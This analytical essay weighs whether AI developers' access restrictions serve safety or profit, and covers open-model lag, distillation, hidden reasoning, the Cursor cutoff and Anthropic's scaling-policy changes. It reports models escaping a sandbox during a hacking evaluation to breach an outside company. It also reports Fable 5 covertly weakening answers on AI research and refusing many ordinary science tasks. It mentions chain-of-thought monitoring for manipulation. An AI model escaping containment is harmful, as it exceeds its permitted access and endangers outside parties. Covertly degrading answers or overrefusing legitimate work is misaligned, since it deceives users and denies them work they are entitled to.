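In July 2026, two of OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, could hack, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment in which they were supposed to work, through a flaw in a program that supplied it with software, and then reached the internet. ORF Middle East calls it the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company during a laboratory's internal evaluation.

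Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and went to the police before anyone knew whose models were responsible. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

OpenAI had not released the weights of these models, but this made no difference, because screening and bans restrain only customers and OpenAI was using the models itself. The refusals were weak because OpenAI had weakened them, as any holder of the weights can. Hosting a model therefore does not make the developer's own use of it safe, and that use needs separate safeguards.

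However, the attack is poor evidence that OpenAI could have published the weights safely. Publishing them would have let anyone weaken the model's refusals as OpenAI did, and most of those people would not have built a sandbox. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that advocates of openness draw a different lesson from the defence, in which Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

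### How soon open models catch up

Even if the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights, an attacker can wait for an equally capable open model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this delay with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher rather than fall within the margin of error.

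Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the index leaves some of them out.

AISI tested hacking ability in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations and they contain no defenders who fight back.

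Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, has a newer estimate for cyber skills, based on GLM-5.2's successor.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period or model | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
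| AISI | Cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened during 2026. Past lags also don't predict the next one. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict when open models will repeat them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

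Several months can help, because defenders can use the new ability too. An organisation with early access can use the model to find flaws in its own software and repair them before attackers have anything similar. In 2024 OpenAI compared this to security researchers' custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, and suggested early access for companies that run critical infrastructure. Defenders appear to have used such a period. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

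Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair, though, and attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but the updates had not reached users. A browser that updates itself closes this gap quickly, but hospitals are slower. An opponent of releasing dangerous capabilities told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. So four months may be ample for some defenders and far too little for others.

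### Marginal risk

The lag also affects how much harm a developer prevents by withholding a particular model. This is the question of marginal risk, for which Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step analysis. An analyst should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe how much of this harm already happens without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
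4. produce evidence that open models add to the harm;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. The six may still be right, but none is enough to show that open models increase the risk. For example, a study might find that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the internet.

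Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers already had free tools, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but an open image model can be tuned to depict a specific person, after which people with no skill can use it on a phone or laptop. In documented cases, people had already used open models to make these images.

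The judgement on images probably still holds, because people can use the models released then, whatever developers withhold now. The cyber judgement needs revising, because a low marginal risk can no longer be assumed. That judgement rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep access to better tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools, but the Firefox result shows an open model producing working attacks, which nobody had demonstrated to Kapoor and colleagues' satisfaction in early 2024.

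There is still little evidence of real attacks with open models, partly because nobody keeps records of what people do with a model on a private server. Anthropic, by contrast, can publish what people did with Claude. Analysts who rely on documented misuse will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of open models relative to hosted ones.

Hosting a model also does less for safety once open models catch up with it. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would have given attackers hacking skills that no open model had. By the end of June, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and get about the same performance on short tasks, though not in long attacks. That made the cyber risk a much weaker reason to withhold Opus 4.6 but left the commercial reasons as strong as before. AISI tested only hacking, so a developer could still have grounds for caution in another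 field, such as biology.

This reasoning can mislead when many developers use it in turn. Each can point to a slightly weaker public model and call its release a small addition. After several such releases, attackers have a far more capable model than anyone would have published in one step.

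## Which access restrictions serve safety, which serve profit, and which serve both?

Developers of closed models usually do more than keep the weights secret. They may also record what customers do, block answers on certain subjects, hide the model's reasoning, forbid customers from building rival models, or refuse service to whole countries. Each restriction needs its own justification, because a good reason to keep the weights private is not necessarily a good reason to cut off a competitor.

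For each restriction, we can ask what harm it prevents, what revenue it protects, and whether a narrower rule would prevent the same harm. Almost any restriction prevents some harm, because limiting use of a model also limits misuse. But if a narrower rule would protect the public equally well, safety is a poor explanation for the broader one.

Withholding the weights serves both purposes, since it protects the safeguards and makes the developer the only seller. A narrower rule would withhold a model's weights only while it can do dangerous things that no open-weight model can. Dario Amodei came close to endorsing such a rule in July 2026, when he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good", according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. A developer that followed this rule would release the weights of its older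 models as open-weight models caught up, and would lose most of what it still earned from them.

### Restrictions that cost sales

Monitoring and refusals tend to put customers off, so they are hard to explain as a moat. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The two share the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations.

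Anthropic keeps business customers' data from both models for 30 days to help it detect misuse. Companies that handle sensitive data objected. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have held a copy of its secret questions.

Some companies also worry that an AI developer could use their data to build competing products. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic said that its staff can't read the stored conversations and that it won't train models on them, but customers have little means of checking. The retention rule already covers only Anthropic's most capable models, and an exemption for trusted testers would narrow it further.

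Refusals can also cost Anthropic sales. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, so a biologist has little reason to pay for it if her questions go to Opus 4.8 anyway.

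A narrower rule would check who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic does this to some extent. Its later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same capabilities, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. Vetting lets a hospital's security team do work that the public version would refuse, but it adds paperwork and requires Anthropic to decide who deserves trust.

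A company also gives up sales when it bans a region. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and cites national security. The ban may protect some revenue indirectly by making it harder for Chinese competitors to study the model. Resellers evade the ban by offering access through networks of fake accounts, and the state-sponsored group behind the GTG-1002 campaign used Claude despite it.

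A narrower rule would exclude the Chinese military, the security services and their suppliers, but would still let a hospital in Chengdu buy access. But to apply it, Anthropic would have to find out who controls each customer, which is much harder than finding out where the customer is. So there is a reasonable safety argument for the broad ban, even though it turns away many harmless customers.

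### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can run to tens of thousands of tokens. It helps customers understand why a model made a mistake, but also helps competitors train their own models to reason the same way.

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's chain of thought and gave users a summary instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, "competitive advantage" and the chance to monitor the chain of thought among the factors OpenAI considered. Monitoring is the safety reason. OpenAI hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating a user. This works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite or within policy.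 It also did not want to show users the unfiltered result.

OpenAI could monitor a model's chain of thought even if customers could read it too, as long as it didn't train the model to change what it writes there. Secrecy helps monitoring indirectly. If customers complained about offensive passages, OpenAI would be tempted to train the model not to produce them, which would make the text less useful for monitoring. The commercial benefit is more direct, because secrecy keeps rivals from training on the text.

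OpenAI treats its open-weight models differently. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells hosts to return the raw text with the answer unless the request excludes it, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". OpenAI could hardly have hidden the text from people who run the model themselves. Still, it was willing to publish a model whose unfiltered reasoning anyone could read, so it evidently doesn't consider such text always too dangerous to show.

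As of late 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives API customers the raw chain of thought of its hosted models. OpenAI returns it only in a form that customers can't read. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, and nothing is the default on its newest models, according to its developer guide, *Thinking*. Anthropic may also refuse requests for Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. Both companies charge customers for the hidden tokens.

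The stated reasons for restricting access have changed more than the practice. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users see only summaries "for safety", and Anthropic's guide mentions "preventing misuse". These explanations no longer mention competitive advantage, but it probably still matters to OpenAI, which has more rivals now than in 2024.

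Anthropic counts distillation as "misuse." *Preserved thinking* explains that Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to keep others from training on it, because a model trained that way could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic tightened these controls in autumn 2026. On several models, if a new customer edits an earlier part of a conversation, Claude can no longer use the reasoning it produced after that part. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule applies to all customers.

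Developers often make such edits for innocent reasons, like shortening a long conversation or giving the model a new tool halfway through a task. They now have to rework their software or let Claude continue without the earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. Anthropic also stops one customer from using reasoning that another customer's account produced. That makes distillation harder and protects private information if somebody leaks a conversation.

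A narrower rule would let vetted researchers and auditors read the raw text under contract. Competitors still wouldn't get it, and more people could look for signs that a model was deceiving its users. Without such a rule, the public depends on the developer to do this monitoring and report its findings honestly.

### Distillation and competing models

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

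Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. OpenAI has similarly accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create R1, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

Anthropic objects to competitors copying Claude on grounds of both property and safety. It complains that a competitor can quickly and cheaply acquire what Anthropic spent a great deal of money developing. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, so people could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that publishing their weights would multiply the danger.

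Suppose a careful American company distils Claude and gives its own model equally strong safeguards. Anthropic loses just as much as it would if the company had left the safeguards out, but it has almost no safety complaint. If a laboratory instead trains a powerful model without using Claude and publishes it without safeguards, Anthropic has no property complaint, but the public faces the same danger as if the laboratory had copied Claude.

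Some evidence supports the safety complaint. Two of the three accused laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, made models (V4-Pro and Kimi K3) whose safeguards did little to hinder government testers. But we don't know how much of these models' ability came from Claude. Anthropic claims that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models but gives no measurement. DeepSeek, which makes some of the strongest open models, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

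The campaigns mostly targeted reasoning, programming and tool use, which Anthropic describes as the abilities that most set Claude apart. Customers pay for these abilities, so the campaigns were a commercial threat. But a model that programs well is also better at hacking. If Anthropic blocked only openly dangerous questions, a competitor could still copy much of the ability that makes a model dangerous, which is a safety reason to limit distillation more broadly.

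Anthropic also makes a national security argument. It fears that Chinese laboratories will pass what they copy to the military and surveillance services, and that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips. In his July letter, Amodei named authoritarian governments catching up with the United States as his main concern, and he urged policymakers to crack down on large-scale distillation. By this reasoning, even a copy with perfect safeguards would be a threat if an authoritarian government had it. The argument may be right, but a company that only wanted to keep its competitors behind would favor the same policy.

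Critics point out that AI companies also learned from other people's work. In the Hindustan Times article, Mark Suman, who runs the AI company Maple, says Anthropic distilled "the entire Internet without paying royalties". This weakens Anthropic's moral claim to its outputs, but it doesn't make a copy without safeguards any less dangerous.

A narrower rule would allow a company to train on Claude's answers if it promised to give the new model comparable safeguards. Companies that create thousands of fake accounts would presumably break that promise, so Anthropic would still need technical limits on bulk copying. But it could make exceptions for customers it can identify and hold to a contract.

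The contracts usually forbid more than the safety argument requires. The large laboratories' terms commonly bar customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models. These clauses are mainly commercial, because they apply to models that compete, whether or not those models are dangerous. A company would violate one by training a harmless chatbot that takes customers from OpenAI, but it might comply while training a hazardous biology model that competes with nobody. A rule that required safeguards on any model trained from the outputs would cover the biology model and still allow the chatbot.

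### Fable 5 and AI research

With Fable 5, Anthropic not only forbade customers to build certain things but also made the model worse at helping them. Within hours of the release, readers found a paragraph about the change in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weaker answers when it detected work on cutting-edge AI, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic might weaken an answer by rewriting the request or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic told users when Fable 5 rerouted a question about biology or hacking, but not when it weakened an answer about AI research.

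Anthropic argued that the limits avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A spokeswoman later said the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using its models in ways that create severe safety risks. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Those requests were concentrated among people doing a particular kind of research, some of whom could lose most of the model's value.

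Hiding the limits may have made them harder to get around, since someone who receives a refusal knows to rephrase the question or open another account. It also meant honest users couldn't trust the answers they paid for. A researcher could spend days on a method that Fable 5 explained badly because of the hidden limits, or publish test results that understated the model's abilities.

The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users when the restriction applied, but it did not lift the restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* explains that users would now learn when the model refused a request or passed it to a weaker model.

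Open notice removed the deception but not the commercial conflict. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, wrote that the episode strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on using Windows to build programs that compete with its own. The comparison fits a clause against competition but is weaker here, because AI research can create dangers that most Windows programs can't.

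Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised a harder objection for Anthropic to answer. If faster AI research is dangerous, then Anthropic's own research with its best model is dangerous too, and the company hadn't limited that. The restriction therefore slows others down while leaving the leading developer free to advance. This makes the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful than the people being held back. It may be more careful than some hostile governments and reckless start-ups, but that is much less obvious for university researchers, including those who study AI safety.

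Anthropic could have verified researchers, as it does for cybersecurity, and given them full access. That would have kept the model from unknown users without treating everyone who works on AI as a threat. But Anthropic would still have chosen which potential competitors could use its best tool.

### The Cursor cutoff

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor concerned a product that had become a direct competitor. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers use models from several companies. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI, announced that it would buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that it completed the purchase in August. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a strong programming agent to compete with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

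On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed a 12 November cutoff. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also cited its responsibility to make sure customers followed the rules when using Astra, its forthcoming model.

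These are credible reasons to distrust a customer. But OpenAI did not say which terms it expected SpaceX to break, and the terms protect several things. Weakening the controls on hacking could harm the public, while using OpenAI's answers to improve SpaceX's own models would mainly hurt OpenAI commercially. The second concern was plausible because SpaceX had announced in June that it was training a model jointly with Cursor.

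*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, interprets the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthened Codex. It also notes that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. The cutoff would therefore have made Cursor less convenient without keeping the models from its users, which fits a dispute between companies better than an effort to keep a dangerous tool from the public.

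Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, describe how a company that supplies a model can refuse access to anyone, and may gain by refusing competing applications once it sells its own. Businesses that depend on the model could then fail through no fault of their own.

OpenAI did not cut Cursor off in the end. It extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs. The agreement also gives the product access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

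A contract with better protections restricts access less than a cutoff does, and OpenAI evidently decided it was enough. Neither company has published the protections or the price, so it is unclear whether safety, money or both changed OpenAI's mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its planned stock market listing, but adds that nothing confirms it. The August threat may even have been a way to get the better contract.

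### Does profit itself make AI safer?

If profit makes AI safer, then even a competition clause is a safety measure, because it helps a careful developer earn more. This argument would undermine the attempt to sort restrictions by whether they serve safety or profit. OpenAI used a version of this argument in 2020, when it said that selling access would help pay for its safety work.

Vipra and Korinek expect the high cost of training to leave a few sellers dominating the market, and they discuss the argument that this could improve safety. Developers under pressure from many rivals may release models early and neglect safety research. A single responsible developer could take more time, which would also give society more time to understand and regulate the technology. A few developers are easier to monitor than many. High prices could also reduce harm if each use carries some risk to other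 people, because a monopolist sells less than competing firms would.

The argument depends on the dominant developer being responsible. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they put safety first, but warn that the profit motive conflicts with such promises. They add that companies in a concentrated market have more to gain from lobbying, which can weaken safety rules.

They also point out that a developer can use monopoly profits to build more powerful models sooner. A small number of rich companies can afford larger training runs than many poorer ones, and may be able to buy up the scarce chips and hire the few people who know how to use them. More capable models can do more damage when they fail or are misused, so the profits that pay for safety research also increase the need for it.

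Suppose a restriction brings in an extra $1 billion, of which the developer spends $100 million on safety research and $600 million on a stronger model. The safety team has more money, but it also has a more dangerous system to deal with and possibly less time to do it. Whether the public is safer depends on what the safety research achieves, how much risk the new model adds, and whether a less careful company would have built the same model anyway.

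So far, the restrictions do not appear to have eased competition among the leading developers, which kept displacing one another at the top of OpenRouter's rankings in 2025. Limits on distillation slow down companies that want to copy a leading model, but they do little to stop Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from competing with models they train themselves. These companies can end up with more money to spend on capabilities while facing the same pressure to move quickly.

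Slowing the followers can still be useful if it gives defenders more time, but that benefit would be the same if the developer earned nothing from the delay. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to new competitors and hold the existing ones to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities.

The comparison below therefore counts only the harm that a restriction prevents directly, and not what the developer might do with the money.

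| Restriction | Harm it prevents | Revenue it protects | Narrower rule | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld weights | People removing safeguards for good | Exclusive sale of the model | Withhold only while no public model is equally dangerous | Both |
| Use monitoring | Repeated or coordinated misuse | Little; some customers leave | Store data only for the most capable models and exempt trusted testers | Safety |
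| Refusals on dangerous subjects | Help with hacking or weapons | Little; some legitimate users leave | Lift refusals for verified customers | Safety |
| Hidden reasoning | Copies without safeguards; pressure to sanitise the reasoning | The lead over rivals who would train on it | Let vetted researchers and auditors read it | Both |
| Limits on distillation | Faster progress by developers with weak safeguards | The lead over cheaper rivals | Let identified customers train on outputs if they keep safeguards | Both |
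| Bans on building competing models | Little that a safeguard requirement would miss | Customers who might move to a new rival | Require safeguards on any model trained from the outputs | Profit |
| Fable 5's limits on AI research | Faster AI development by reckless or hostile groups | The lead over other laboratories | Give verified researchers full access | Both |
| Regional bans | Use by hostile governments | Little directly; copying becomes harder | Exclude military and security customers | Safety, in the sense of national security |
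| Cutting off a rival's product | Misuse by an owner with a record of broken contracts | Sales of the developer's own product | Keep supplying under a stricter contract | Profit, with some safety grounds |

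## How could a safety motive be told apart from a commercial one?

To tell whether a company restricts access for safety or for commercial advantage, we need evidence that we would expect under one motive but not the other. Withheld weights are weak evidence, because a company would keep them private whether it feared misuse or wanted to be the only seller.

### Two counterfactual questions

In principle, we can separate the motives by imagining each of them away. The commercial motive is enough to sustain the restriction if the company would keep it with the danger gone, and the safety motive is enough if the company would keep it while earning nothing from it.

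Suppose keeping a model closed costs a company $50 million a year, because outsiders no longer improve the model for free and some researchers would rather work in the open. Its managers would pay some amount to protect revenue by keeping the model closed, and some amount to prevent harm by doing so. They keep it closed if the two amounts add up to more than $50 million.

| Company | Worth of the revenue ($ million) | Worth of the safety ($ million) | Closed if the danger were gone? | Closed if it earned nothing? |
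|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | Yes | No |
| B | 10 | 80 | No | Yes |
| C | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 30 | 30 | No | No |

Company C would withhold the weights for safety alone or for money alone. If its head says that safety would be enough and a critic says that money would be, both are right. There is no single real reason, just as there isn't when someone who is ill skips a party she never wanted to attend. At company D, neither motive would be enough by itself, and the model stays closed only because the managers have both.

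The first question matters more to someone who wants old models to become public eventually, because A and C will stay closed after the danger has passed. For someone who wants the restriction to last after it stops being profitable, the second matters more, because A and D will then give it up.

Nobody can run these experiments on a real company, and even its managers may not know how they would act. But danger and revenue change over time and differ from model to model, so we can look at what companies do when one changes without the other.

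### Five tests of motive

Five tests follow from this. Each can give a false positive, where a company that only wants profit passes, or a false negative, where a company with a sincere safety motive fails.

A company that restricts access for safety would base its decisions on measured danger, holding back models that do well on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge and publishing those that do badly. This test can mistake a commercial motive for a safety one, mainly because danger and market value tend to rise together, as they do with programming skill. A company interested only in revenue would also keep its strongest models and give away its weakest, so it would look the same from outside. The motives are easier to tell apart when danger and market value differ, as with a specialised biology model that few people would pay for but that could help someone make a pathogen.

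A careful company can fail this test because danger is hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests alone don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A developer in this position might withhold a model that turns out to be harmless. A company may also restrict access because a government asks it to. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

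A restriction adopted for safety should also end when the danger does, for instance once people can download an equally capable model. A company can make this easy to check by stating in advance what would lead it to lift the restriction. Otherwise it can always justify keeping the restriction by naming a new danger. But a company may lift a restriction on time only because the old model has stopped selling, so publishing it costs little and earns goodwill. A sincere company may also have good reason to wait after an open model matches its own on tests, in case the tests missed something.

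A company that turns away paying customers, or delays a product that is ready to sell, gives some evidence of a safety motive, because lost revenue is hard to fake. But the sacrifice may not be real. The company may lack the processors to serve those customers anyway, or it may expect a reputation for caution to win it business from banks and governments later. A safeguard can also be sincere without reducing revenue. Some hospitals may prefer a supplier that screens for misuse, so a company that does this out of real concern may lose nothing.

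It also matters when the company learned what its limits would cost. According to Chatham House, a national security directive of 5 June 2026 required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. If a company adopted such limits when they cost it nothing, that is weak evidence of a safety motive, but keeping them after they start to lose it government contracts is stronger evidence.

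Another test of motive is whether a narrower rule would serve the same safety purpose. This test works best for restrictions that bring in money, such as bans on building competing models. When a restriction reduces sales, even a company that cares only about profit wants the narrowest rule it can defend, so a narrow rule is weak evidence of a safety motive. A sincere company may also fail the test, because narrow rules take longer to write and are harder to enforce. If it starts with a blunt rule under time pressure, we can watch whether it narrows the rule later.

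Finally, a company that believes its own claims about danger should be willing to let outsiders check them, though the terms of the review matter. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete version of its risk report, and they may publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. In February 2026, the company said that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running pilots.

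The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A company can therefore look open to inspection while choosing its inspectors and what they see. A sincere company may also refuse to publish evidence because it would help an attacker. Even a perfect audit would leave the motive uncertain, since a company that cares only about money may own a dangerous model.

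### Costly signals and the delay of Claude

The revenue test applies the theory of costly signals. Anyone can say they care about safety, so saying it is weak evidence. An action is stronger evidence if a company that didn't care about safety would be unwilling to bear its cost.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI. It uses four kinds of cost from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), by the political scientist Kai Quek. Quek derived them by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what happens later. The examples are CSET's.

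- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start and can't recover the money, as when it builds facilities for testing AI models.
- Tied hands: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public commitment to test models works this way, because breaking it damages the sender's reputation.
- Installment costs: the sender commits itself to paying in the future, for instance by agreeing to continuing checks on its systems.
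- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back by doing what it promised. Research into models whose workings people can understand is an example.

CSET counted Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET thought this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off. It judged that Anthropic waited to encourage responsible habits in the industry, not to win a larger market share later. Toner, who co-wrote the analysis, was then on OpenAI's board, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee.

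This reading is plausible, but the delay alone can't establish it. A young company might also wait because its product isn't ready or because it can't yet serve many users. We also don't know how much revenue Anthropic lost, which matters because in Quek's experiments a large installment cost made a threat or promise much more credible, but a small one didn't make it any more credible.

Anthropic's decision to end the delay fits either motive. If it was afraid of starting a race, it had less reason to hold back once ChatGPT had started one. If it was waiting to see whether people wanted a chatbot, ChatGPT had shown that they did. The delay is therefore stronger evidence for a safety motive than the end of the delay is against one.

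### The dropped pause pledge

Quek distinguishes between installment costs that the sender can't escape and those it can stop incurring. Anthropic's restraint was the second kind, because it could have released Claude on any day. Quek argues that such a signal may need something else to bind the sender.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looked like a way to tell the two motives apart. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell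 behind.

The pledge had some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says the safeguards it activated in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost, so the company kept its pledge while doing so was affordable.

Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the more flexible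 system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

We would expect this decision under either motive. A company that wanted to keep selling would drop a promise that might stop it, and a company that thought itself more careful than its rivals would not want to leave the field to them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If she is right that the pledge helped to sell Claude, it was less of a sacrifice than it looked, but Anthropic also gave up something of value by dropping it.

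The episode is better evidence of how binding the commitment was. The main penalty for breaking it was damage to Anthropic's reputation, and the company could avoid an open breach by rewriting the policy first. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

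*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two reasons why promises of this kind weaken. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use advanced AI to threaten their survival, but the logic also applies to companies. First, whoever made the promise may come to gain so much by breaking it that the penalty no longer matters. Anthropic had far more to lose from a pause after investors valued it at $965 billion in 2026 than it had in 2023. Second, the promiser's aims may change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. The delay of Claude is therefore stronger evidence about the people who ran Anthropic at the time than about the company now.

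Anthropic has kept part of its old promise. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it can't match them.

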